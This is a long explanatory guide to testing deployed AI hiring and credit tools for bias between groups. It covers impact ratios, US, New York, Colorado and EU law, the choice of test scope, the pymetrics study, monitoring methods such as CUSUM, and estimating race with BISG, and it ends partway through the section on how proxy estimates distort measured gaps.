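# Testing deployed AI systems for bias: designing the tests, fixing what they find, and deciding who runs them

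## What a bias assessment is and which laws call for one

A bias assessment is a planned check of whether an AI system's outcomes or errors differ between groups of people. Organisations run such checks on systems that screen job applicants, set credit terms, flag benefit claims or match faces. "Bias" here does not refer to political slant or imply that anyone meant to treat a group badly. Some laws and outside reviewers call this a "bias audit".

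Suppose an employer gets several hundred applications for each opening and buys a tool that reads CVs and scores every applicant. Recruiters interview the people with the highest scores. Nobody at the employer built the tool or knows in detail how it weighs a CV, yet the employer has to find out whether it puts women, Black applicants or people over 50 at a disadvantage. Each of these is a protected group, meaning people who share a characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. The company that builds or sells the tool is the vendor (EU law uses the word "provider"), and the employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the tool to make or support decisions. The employer needs to check the deployed system, which is the tool as it runs on real applicants, with the cut-off the employer chose and any review recruiters do afterwards. The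 tool may behave quite differently on the vendor's default settings.

If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women get an interview, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one, which for the women is 40/50, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. The rule does not flag this example, but it would if one fewer woman got an interview, since the ratio would then be 0.78. Because a single decision can change the result, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look closer but does not establish bias. The term "adverse impact" therefore applies only to a gap that is both large (usually a ratio below 0.8) and unlikely to be due to chance.

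### Intent and effect

An employer who turns women away because they are women discriminates intentionally. Disparate impact is a separate legal concept that covers neutral practices that fall harder on one group, whatever the employer intended. Taft's *Executive Order 14281*, a law firm note, gives the example of a high school diploma requirement, which can exclude more people from some protected groups than from others if fewer of them have diplomas. A CV-scoring tool with no field for race or sex can raise the same problem if it marks down employment gaps or particular postcodes, which may correlate with group membership.

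The US Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The theory later spread to housing and credit law, and in 1991 Congress amended Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, to address it (Greenberg Traurig, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*). Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes how a disparate impact case under Title VII has traditionally run. The plaintiff shows a significant statistical disparity and ties it to a specific practice. The employer may answer that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another procedure that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

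So a gap alone does not make a tool unlawful under this theory. But an assessment can provide evidence for each step of the case by measuring the gap, testing whether the score relates to the job, and comparing the tool with other tools or settings. An employer who has computed only the impact ratio has completed only the first of these steps.

### Why a test before launch is not enough

Many vendors test a tool before they sell it, and a deployer may well test it again before switching it on. Both results become outdated. The applicants change when the employer advertises in new places or hires for a new kind of job, the vendor retrains or replaces the model, and the deployer changes its own settings, often for reasons unrelated to fairness.

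To illustrate the last of these, suppose that 50 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women get through with a cut-off of 60 points, an impact ratio of 0.96. Applications pile up, so the employer raises the cut-off to 75. Now 20 men and 14 women get through, and the ratio is 0.70, even though the model is the same one that passed at launch.

A system's output can also become its training data. If a vendor uses the people a system selected last year as examples of "good hires" to train next year's version, an early gap can become entrenched. The EU AI Act calls for particular attention to bias where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations" (consolidated text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

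### Laws that deal with testing directly

The law closest to the case above is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped use, develop or distribute the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The employer is responsible for having the audit done, even if the vendor arranges it.

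The law applies only to jobs linked to an office in the city. The city's rules also limit it to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. An employer whose recruiters simply interview the top scorers is covered, but one that gives the score the same weight as a written test and a reference probably isn't. The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, so an audit can satisfy the law without examining age or disability.

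Comparing men and women overall can hide disparities between combinations of sex and race. In a worked example in New York City's rules, a CV-screening tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, a nearly even impact ratio of 0.979. When the same figures are also broken down by race, the selection rate is 52.2% for white men and 42.0% for Black men, a ratio of 0.806. The ratio for Native American women is 0.789, but it is based on only 7 selections among 17 people. Auditors may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, as long as the published summary explains the omission and still gives the category's numbers and selection rate.

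Some tools score applicants without selecting any. For these, the auditor computes each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample, and compares the rates in the same way. In the city's example of a tool that rates "culture fit", White applicants have a ratio of 0.58 against Hispanic applicants, the group with the highest scoring rate.

An employer with a ratio of 0.58 must publish it under Local Law 144, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms in its guidance that employers need not take any specific action on the results, though it reminds them that other laws forbid discrimination. Employers can be fined for skipping the audit or the notices, up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

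Colorado passed a law that went much further, but replaced it before its duties took effect. The 2024 AI Act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to run risk-management programmes, carry out impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group critical of the change, also lists a duty to report to the state Attorney General. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the Act in April 2026, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case, objecting in particular to the provisions on algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed the bill that repealed and replaced the Act.

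The replacement law applies to decisions on or after 1 January 2027 and contains no general duty to test for bias. According to *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, a summary by the law firm Constangy, employers must tell people that an automated tool will materially influence a decision about them. After an unfavourable decision, employers have 30 days to explain the tool's part in it. The person affected can correct wrong data and ask for review by a trained human with authority to overturn the result, so far as that is commercially reasonable. Employers must keep records for at least three years.

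Human review helps an applicant who suspects a mistake in her own case, but it is a poor way to find a gap between groups, because a reviewer sees one file at a time and each decision can look defensible on its own. Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law still applies, and an employer who never measures for gaps will learn about one when someone sues.

The EU AI Act still requires vendors of "high-risk" systems to look for bias, but the EU has postponed the date the duty takes effect. High-risk systems include tools for recruitment and for judging creditworthiness. Vendors must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. They must also manage risk throughout the AI system's life, in what Article 9 describes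 as a "continuous iterative process" that includes reviewing data gathered after the product is on the market. A vendor of a listed system can argue that its product poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Vendors can't use this exemption for systems that profile people, as tools that score applicants on their CVs generally do.

The Act covers a longer period than New York City's rules but is less specific about how to measure bias. Its examination for bias covers data sets, whereas a New York auditor works from the tool's results. Tests must use metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, but vendors choose ones appropriate to the system's purpose, and the Act has no equivalent of the impact ratio. The July 2026 amendments also widen the permission to process sensitive personal data to detect bias, but do not require anyone to do so.

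The same amendments moved the deadlines to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as machinery or medical devices (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A recruitment tool already on the market before the 2027 date comes under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A "substantial modification" is a change that the vendor did not foresee in its original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. It is hard to predict how much routine retraining will count. A private employer could be using an older tool well into 2028 without the Act requiring anyone to examine it for bias.

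### Discrimination law and the federal retreat

Apart from New York City's audit rule, American employers' main legal reason to measure bias has been the risk of losing a disparate-impact case. The federal government is now trying to remove that risk.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025, with the stated aim of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The administration argues in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) that the theory treats different outcomes as a sign of unlawful discrimination and so pushes organisations to rebalance results by race, in breach of the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment. The worry about quotas is real, since an employer afraid of lawsuits may find it easier to adjust its results than to defend its test. But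 the administration's description leaves out the employer's defence, under which a practice with a business justification can be lawful even if it produces a large gap between groups.

The order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* lists the Justice Department, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau among those agencies, so the order covers lending as well as hiring. In December 2025 the Justice Department issued a rule ending disparate-impact liability for organisations that receive federal funds. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission also said it would stop pursuing disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

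On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. These are the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule and which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Knappenberger reports that the office would keep disparate-impact claims but make them much harder to win. An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The person suing would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap between groups, rule out other causes, and identify an alternative that works equally well.

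Federal agencies have begun to act on the opinion. The OPM, which manages the federal workforce, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC has prepared its own repeal, which Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes as under White House review. The National Law Review gives January 2027 as the projected effective date.

These changes do not repeal Title VII or Congress's 1991 amendment to it. Courts can still disagree with the Justice Department, and people who believe a tool has harmed them can still sue, but a federal agency is now less likely to bring the case. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* describes the practical effect of the OPM's change on private employers as limited.

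New York State, by contrast, has written disparate impact into its Human Rights Law through an amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025. The amendment largely confirms what the state's courts already accepted. An employer whose AI tool has a disparate impact can defend itself by showing that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and that no less discriminatory practice would meet the need. Hall, in *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, points out that the audit figures Local Law 144 requires New York City employers to publish could support a claim under the state law. The city doesn't penalize an employer for a ratio of 0.58, but if the employer publishes that figure and keeps using the tool, a claimant can use it as the first step of a case. California has its own employment rules, which employers there need to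 check separately.

Two federal developments could still disrupt the state and city laws. The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes that Trump's order asks the Attorney General to determine whether federal authority overrides state laws on disparate impact. The EEOC also proposed in July 2026 to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workers, and approved the change 2–1 in December, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026). New York City's rules take their race and sex categories from the federal reporting form, the EEO-1. The vote does not cancel the city's audits, but the city may have to write the categories into its own rules.

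The Supreme Court may settle part of the argument. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the justices will review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute, and that their ruling could also apply to employment.

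## Deciding what to test, for whom and how often

The employer with the CV-scoring tool can get quite different results from the same records, depending on which decision it examines, how much of the process it includes, which groups it compares, which months it counts and whether it analyses different jobs separately. Someone should write these choices down before computing any ratios, because anyone who has already seen the results can usually find a scope under which the tool passes.

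### The decision and the steps around it

An assessment needs an outcome that a person either gets or doesn't get, such as a score above the cut-off, an interview or a job offer. Outcomes other than the obvious one may also matter. The *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook*, which Virginia's data office (ODGA) wrote for public agencies, includes a made-up benefits system that approves 58% of applicants aged 18 to 34 and 68% of those aged 35 to 54. The younger group also waits 16 days for a decision, against 13 for the older one, a difference that a check of approvals alone would miss.

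The employer can test the model alone by feeding it applications and comparing the scores. This isolates the contribution of the vendor's product, and a vendor can do it without knowing how each customer uses the tool. But applicants' outcomes also depend on the employer's cut-off and what recruiters do next. For scoring tools, the audit rule in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) compares the share of each group that scores above the median, regardless of the employer's cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 13 are men and 7 are women. The audit would give an impact ratio of 1.00, while the ratio for interviews is 0.54.

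Testing the whole process has a limit too, since the employer can't tell from a final figure where the gap arose. The table below converts the percentages in a made-up hiring example from Virginia ODGA to counts, assuming each percentage is a share of everyone who applied. "Ratio at this stage" compares only the people who reached that stage.

| Stage | Men (600 applied) | Women (400 applied) | Ratio at this stage | Ratio from the start |
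|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed screening | 210 | 92 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Interviewed | 72 | 28 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Offered a job | 24 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Screening causes the largest disparity, so the tool is the place to look first. An assessor who examined only the interview stage or only the offer stage would find a ratio above 0.8 and might stop there. But even if screening showed no disparity, the two later stages together would leave a ratio of 0.76, so the employer needs both columns.

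Under the federal Uniform Guidelines, enforcement agencies first consider whether the total selection process has an adverse impact. If it doesn't, they generally don't examine the individual steps, although they can ask for an evaluation of single components in unusual circumstances (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). This gives employers limited protection, because a private plaintiff can still attribute a disparity to one specific practice.

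### Groups and combinations of groups

Virginia ODGA gives its agencies a far longer list of protected characteristics than the one in New York City's audit rule. It includes age, disability, religion, marital status, veteran status and, for housing and lending, lawful source of income. Few assessors could test all of them at once. The guidebook has agencies record, for each characteristic, whether it appears in the data, whether it could affect outcomes and whether it needs testing.

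The choice of which characteristics to test should depend mostly on whether they could affect outcomes, and the tool's inputs are a good guide to that. A CV tool that reads graduation dates has information about age. One that marks down employment gaps may disadvantage women who took time off to care for children, as well as people with disabilities. A lack of demographic data is a poor reason to leave a group out. Virginia ODGA tells agencies that missing data does not exempt them from testing, and suggests that they estimate group membership or collect the data in future.

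Each characteristic added to a test multiplies the number of groups. New York City's categories give 14 combinations of sex and race, and adding three age bands and a yes-or-no question on disability would raise that to 84. The city's worked example has 2,571 applicants in its table of combinations, so 84 groups would average about 31 people each, and the smallest would have almost none. It makes sense to test every combination of sex and race where the groups are large enough, and to add other combinations where the system's inputs or past complaints suggest a problem.

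Assessors disagree about how small a group can be and still be tested. Virginia ODGA recommends at least 100 people per group, though its own example of combined groups uses 45, 52 and 67. New York City lets auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data, which would allow them to drop three of the 14 combinations in the city's example. The Uniform Guidelines also use 2%, but of the area's labour force or the applicable workforce (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). The difference matters when few people from a group apply. If a group makes up 10% of local workers but sends only 1% of the applications, perhaps because the advert or application form puts people off, a New York auditor may omit it, but the federal guidelines would have the employer check it.

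Merging small groups is sometimes the only way to get a usable number, and Virginia ODGA allows it for related groups, such as everyone over 55. Averaging across a merged group can hide the gap the assessor was looking for, so the report should still give the count for each original group.

### The period

A longer period provides more cases, but it can mix results from old settings with results from the current one. Suppose 100 men and 100 women applied under each setting at the employer that raised its cut-off from 60 points to 75. Over the whole year, 70 of 200 men and 62 of 200 women got through, an impact ratio of 0.89. That passes the four-fifths rule, even though the ratio under the current cut-off is 0.70.

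The period should therefore start no earlier than the last change to the model, the cut-off or the human review. New York City doesn't require this, and in one of DCWP's examples an employer supplies three years of its own data for an audit. Even a week-old audit can consist mostly of decisions that predate the current version of the tool.

Using only data from after the last change may leave too few cases. When a gap appears but the numbers are too small to be reliable, the Uniform Guidelines, in the text archived from the Department of Labor, let the agencies consider evidence from a longer period, or from elsewhere if the procedure was "used in the same manner in similar circumstances". An assessor who needs older data can apply the same condition to it, and should show the months before and after any change separately.

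### One job, one employer or every customer

An assessor can analyse each job separately, combine all of one employer's jobs, or pool the records of everyone who uses the vendor's product. Pooling gives large numbers and stable percentages, but it can also reverse the result, as in this example with two jobs and two groups of 1,000 applicants.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio |
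|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 240 of 800 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.67, against B |
| Job 2 | 180 of 200 (90%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 0.78, against B |
| Both jobs pooled | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.70, against A |

Group B does worse than group A in both jobs but better overall, because a pooled rate is an average weighted by where each group's members apply. Most of group B applied to job 2, which accepts most applicants, so its pooled rate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 60%. Most of group A applied to job 1, which is harder to get, so its pooled rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90% = 42%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An employer that trusted the pooled figure would try to help group A, which would widen the gaps in both jobs.

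Pooling can also raise a false alarm. If 25% of each group's applicants were selected for job 1 and 80% for job 2, with the same pattern of applications, the pooled rates would be 36% for group A and 69% for group B. Group A would have a ratio of 0.52 even though both groups had the same selection rate within each job.

US federal guidance has long used the single job as its unit of analysis. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should keep records showing the impact of the selection process "for each job" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). The EEOC plans to rescind these record-keeping requirements through a separate proposal, according to *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026), but the arithmetic does not depend on the rule.

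New York City's DCWP rule allows an employer that has used a tool to rely on an audit that includes other employers' records, if it contributed its own. The employer may do this even if it has enough data for a separate audit, so one with a poor ratio could publish a better-looking figure that mostly describes other companies. The rule sets only minimum requirements, however, and an employer can ask the auditor to add a table for each job.

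### The pymetrics study

The best evidence on what pooling hides comes from pymetrics, a vendor whose online games screen job applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, covering December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not edit or veto the research.

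Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role play from how random people in its database play. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as "recommend". The researchers treat the rest as rejections, since a position received 2,404 applications on average and recruiters could hardly read them all.

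Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, so every group passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported the same kind of aggregate result and found nothing that would warrant scrutiny.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions they could test (10.62%) and against Asian applicants in 47 of 883 (5.32%). For each group, the rest of the 1,746 positions had too little data on race to test.

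The affected positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended these applicants at the rate of the most-favoured group in each position, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, gives the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications. The paper reports that 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one affected position.

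Grouping positions by broad occupation hid the problem almost as well as pooling them all. The average ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average for Black applicants was 0.81, yet about one position in six showed adverse impact against them.

Testing sex and race together also changed the results. Only 1.75% of positions showed adverse impact against women as a whole, while 8.48% showed it against Black women, and those positions received 43.84% of Black women's applications. Part of the increase may come from the comparison itself, because the best-performing of many small groups tends to have a higher rate than the best of a few large ones. Even so, an assessor who tested sex and race only separately would have had no reason to examine the results for Black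 women.

Missing data limits all these figures. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the total harm, because they could not count affected people who gave no race, or positions where fewer than 30 people gave one. That inference is fair, but it is less clear whether the 10.62% would rise or fall with complete data, because applicants who state their race may differ from those who don't.

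The study also measures the model's recommendations, not who was hired. Some clients sorted applicants into three or five tiers instead of using the 0.5 cut-off, so their actual gaps could be larger or smaller. The researchers could not tell whether a less discriminatory alternative existed, so the results don't establish that any employer broke the law. An earlier audit, which pymetrics funded, found that the seven models it inspected were built to avoid adverse impact.

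The case against relying on the pooled figures still holds. Each client's model learned from that client's own employees, so the pooled rate combined results from hundreds of different models, and no applicant faced that combination. The researchers recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact per position. They also note that New York City's worked example appears to merge several employers' data into one table.

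### What splitting the data costs

Analyzing each position separately leaves fewer people in each comparison. The pymetrics data contain roughly 155,000 applications from people who said they were Black, an average of fewer than 90 per position. Most employers have far less data. If 20 women apply for a job, a single decision changes their selection rate by five percentage points, and a serious gap may be impossible to distinguish from chance.

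It also means more tests, and therefore more false alarms. Of 100 tests at the usual 5% significance level on a tool that treats all groups equally, about five will show a significant gap by chance. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this, which cut the number of positions showing adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82. The correction reduces false alarms, but it also causes assessors to miss some real gaps.

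A reasonable compromise is to test each job separately and combine only jobs that share a model version, a cut-off and a similar set of applicants. If the numbers are still too small, the assessor can compute the gap within each job and average those gaps, which avoids the reversal in the two-job example. An average, such as the 0.84 for Black applicants at pymetrics, can still hide the results for individual jobs, so anyone who reports one should list those results too.

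### When to test again

The Uniform Guidelines, like New York City's audit rule, call for a check at least once a year. A fixed date is easy to enforce and requires a check even when nothing seems wrong. But if changes come at random through the year, they go unexamined for six months on average. Updating a model doesn't change the city's one-year deadline unless the new version counts as a different tool.

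In addition to scheduled tests, Virginia ODGA says agencies should test whenever they retrain or update the model, after a significant incident, and when the affected population or the use of the system changes. Each of these triggers depends on somebody noticing the event, and each misses some cases.

A new model version is the clearest trigger for retesting, provided the vendor announces it. The assessor should run the old and new versions on the same applications, so that a change in who applied isn't mistaken for a change in the model. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) used simulations to check how reliable such comparisons are when the assessor knows the true outcomes. A 95% interval should contain the real change in the gap between groups 95% of the time. Intervals from one common resampling method did so 92.20% of the time, and those from a close variant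 only 84.55%. Ceross and Zhu call for a decision margin set in advance and separate results for each group. Separate results matter because a gap can also shrink just because the tool got worse for the group that was ahead.

A changed cut-off is easier to test because the employer already has the scores. Applying the 75-point cut-off to last month's applicants would have shown the ratio of 0.70 before anyone lost an interview. This trigger fails when the cut-off changes without anyone deciding to change it, as may happen when recruiters get twice as many applications and stop reading halfway down the list.

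The applicants can change while the tool stays the same. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), a partly simulated study, found that the racial gap in favourable outcomes varied between about 1 and 3 percentage points across test years, with the largest shifts under simulated recession conditions in 2020–2021. These changes are small, and an employer can't use them to predict how much its own gap will move, but they suggest testing again after a new recruitment campaign or a sharp change in the job market. Counting applicants by group won't reveal changes within a group, such as women applying this year with less experience than those who applied last year.

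Complaints can expose problems that no metric covers, such as a form that doesn't work with a screen reader. Virginia ODGA suggests a formal audit when the complaint rate rises by 25%, but an employer that usually gets eight complaints a quarter would reach that point with two more. A lack of complaints means even less, because rejected applicants rarely see how others fared and may not know that software scored them.

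Continuous monitoring covers some of the time between tests. For high-risk systems, Virginia ODGA recommends daily automated checks and monthly formal assessments, with a warning when the impact ratio drops below 0.85. Daily ratios suit a benefits agency with thousands of cases, but they would vary widely from day to day at an employer that makes ten decisions a day. Such an employer can use a rolling window, such as the last 500 applicants, and look for a persistent gap.

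One standard method, known as CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they amount to an alarm. The version in *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing clinical risk models, compares patients on Medicaid or without insurance with commercially insured patients, in rolling windows of 1,200. At each window it updates a running total:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + (S_t − μ₀) − κ)

Here S_t is the current gap in error rates, μ₀ is the average gap during a baseline period, and κ is a small allowance for noise, set at 0.005. The alarm goes off when the total C_t reaches a threshold of at least 0.15. If the gap widens from a baseline of 0.050 to 0.085, each window adds 0.030 to the total, so a threshold of 0.15 triggers the alarm after five windows. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to catch a real change, so *KAISEN* reports both the detection delay and the expected time between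 false alarms.

This monitor measures change from the baseline, so it doesn't flag a gap that was there from the start. A monitor with a fixed limit can flag such a gap, but it can also miss changes. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) followed 21 combinations of model and data set after an adjustment meant to narrow their gaps. The monitor flagged nine of them within two steps of deployment, because the adjustment had never brought the gap under the limit of 0.1. Seven to eight steps into a simulated shift, it flagged five more. It never flagged the remaining seven, including one whose gap rose from 0.010 to nearly 0.13 but didn't stay high long enough to trigger a flag. The researchers chose the size of each shift, so these counts don't show how often real systems go wrong.

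Monitoring is also limited to the data the organisation records. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that estimating a model's fairness without labels such as true outcomes or group membership is very difficult and in some cases provably impossible. An employer can track selection rates if it knows applicants' sex and race, but it never learns how the people it rejected would have done in the job.

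A workable schedule for the employer with the CV tool would be to monitor a few selection rates in its largest jobs, compare results before and after every planned change to the model or cut-off, and run a full assessment once a year. The yearly assessment can cover what monitoring leaves out, including smaller jobs, combinations of groups and the recruiters' decisions. It is also the time to reset the monitor's baseline, but only after someone has examined and accepted the current gap. Otherwise, any gap that grew during the year becomes part of the baseline, and the monitor will no longer flag it.

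## Getting outcome records and data on group membership

To compute selection rates, the employer with the CV tool needs to know what happened to each applicant and which groups each one belongs to. It usually has the outcomes, but often in separate places, with scores stored by the vendor and interviews and offers recorded in the employer's recruitment software. Someone has to join the two sets of records by application number and keep the date, job, model version and cut-off in each row. Otherwise nobody can later separate decisions made with a cut-off of 60 points from those made with a cut-off of 75.

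Data on group membership is harder to get. Most institutions that run audits have incomplete data because they never asked, people declined to answer, or their records are inconsistent, according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025). US lenders also face a legal obstacle, which Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but its regulations generally bar them from collecting applicants' race except for mortgages. A car lender therefore cannot directly check whether it complies.

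### Where the data can come from

The best source is the tool's past decisions on real applicants, joined to the group membership those applicants reported on an optional form. The employer should store the answers where neither recruiters nor the tool can see them. The main weakness is that answers can be missing, as they were for most applicants in the pymetrics study. Applicants who expect discrimination may be the most likely to leave the question blank.

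An organisation that didn't ask people about their group membership at the time can survey them later. LinkedIn's voluntary survey provides race data for only about 6% of its US members, according to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. The researchers modelled who responds, to correct for members choosing whether to answer. The corrected estimates had the right direction, but their size was hard to calibrate and every AI system needed its own correction, so LinkedIn dropped the approach. An employer would probably do worse, since rejected applicants have little reason to answer its survey.

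Linkage means getting people's group membership from records held by another organization. North Carolina's voter file, for example, lists names and self-reported race, so an assessor could match applicants to it. Some matches will fail because people have moved, changed their names or never registered. Xin and colleagues point to UK government work on trusted intermediaries, which would link the records and run the test without showing the company anyone's race. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) notes that such data is still hard to access.

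An assessor who uses test data builds or chooses the cases, and so knows which group each one belongs to. This makes test data useful before launch and for groups with few real applicants. But the results apply to the employer's own applicants only to the extent that the test cases resemble them. Some New York auditors have used scores from a random number generator. New York City accepts test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit.

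If none of these sources is available, an American assessor can estimate race from names and addresses.

### Estimating race from name and address

The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates a person's race from their surname and where they live. It works because some surnames are much more common in some racial groups than in others, and because many American neighbourhoods are segregated. Researchers developed it to study disparities in health care, and federal regulators later used it in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether estimates of race could support the large penalties in those cases.

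For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

P(r | s), from a Census list of surnames, is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r. P(g | r), also from the Census, is the share of members of group r in the country who live in area g. The assessor multiplies the two for each group, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

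The table works through one applicant with made-up figures, and with three groups instead of the usual six.

| Group | Share of people with this surname | Share of the group living in this ZIP code | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.161 |
| Black | 0.40 | 0.0006 | 0.00024 | 0.774 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 0.065 |

Based on surname alone, the applicant is more likely to be White. Adding the ZIP code makes the applicant more likely to be Black, because a Black American in the example is six times as likely as a White American to live there. If the location figures for the two groups were swapped, the applicant's probability of being Black would drop to 0.11. An earlier LinkedIn paper, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), gives a real example in which someone named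 Diaz in ZIP code 90403 has a 0.81 probability of being Hispanic and a 0.134 probability of being White.

The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. That is often untrue. Relatives with the same surname may live near each other, and the Census category "Asian" combines people of Indian, Chinese and Vietnamese descent, who tend to have different surnames and live in different places.

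The Census data also have gaps. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files omit many minority surnames because they are rare, so the errors are uneven across races. Several newer versions of the method are designed to reduce these errors. One adds first names as a third factor in the formula. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) adds data from state voter files on where surnames occur. For surnames missing from the Census list, *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) replaces the generic default with a prediction based on the name itself.

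### How the estimates distort a measured gap

An assessor can use these probabilities to label each applicant with the most likely group, or can count the applicant in the table as 0.774 of a Black applicant and 0.161 of a White one. With the second method, a group's selection rate is the sum of its probabilities among the people selected, divided by the sum among everyone who applied. The measured gap can be badly wrong with either method.

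Xin and colleagues tested the labelling method, in the version that includes first names, on 1.85 million North Carolina voters whose self-reported race they knew. It labelled 280,480 of the 433,825 Black voters as Black (65%) and 140,072 as White (32%). The 73.9% accuracy the paper gives for Black voters is the share of people labelled Black who were Black. To estimate how many Black applicants the method will miss, an assessor needs the 65% figure.

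About 22% of the people labelled Black were White, so that group's average partly reflects White voters. To measure the effect, Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and sex. By self-reported race, Black voters' monthly premiums were $2.66 higher than White voters'. Mixing the groups would by itself have shrunk this gap to $1.71, but the gap by estimated race was $3.42.

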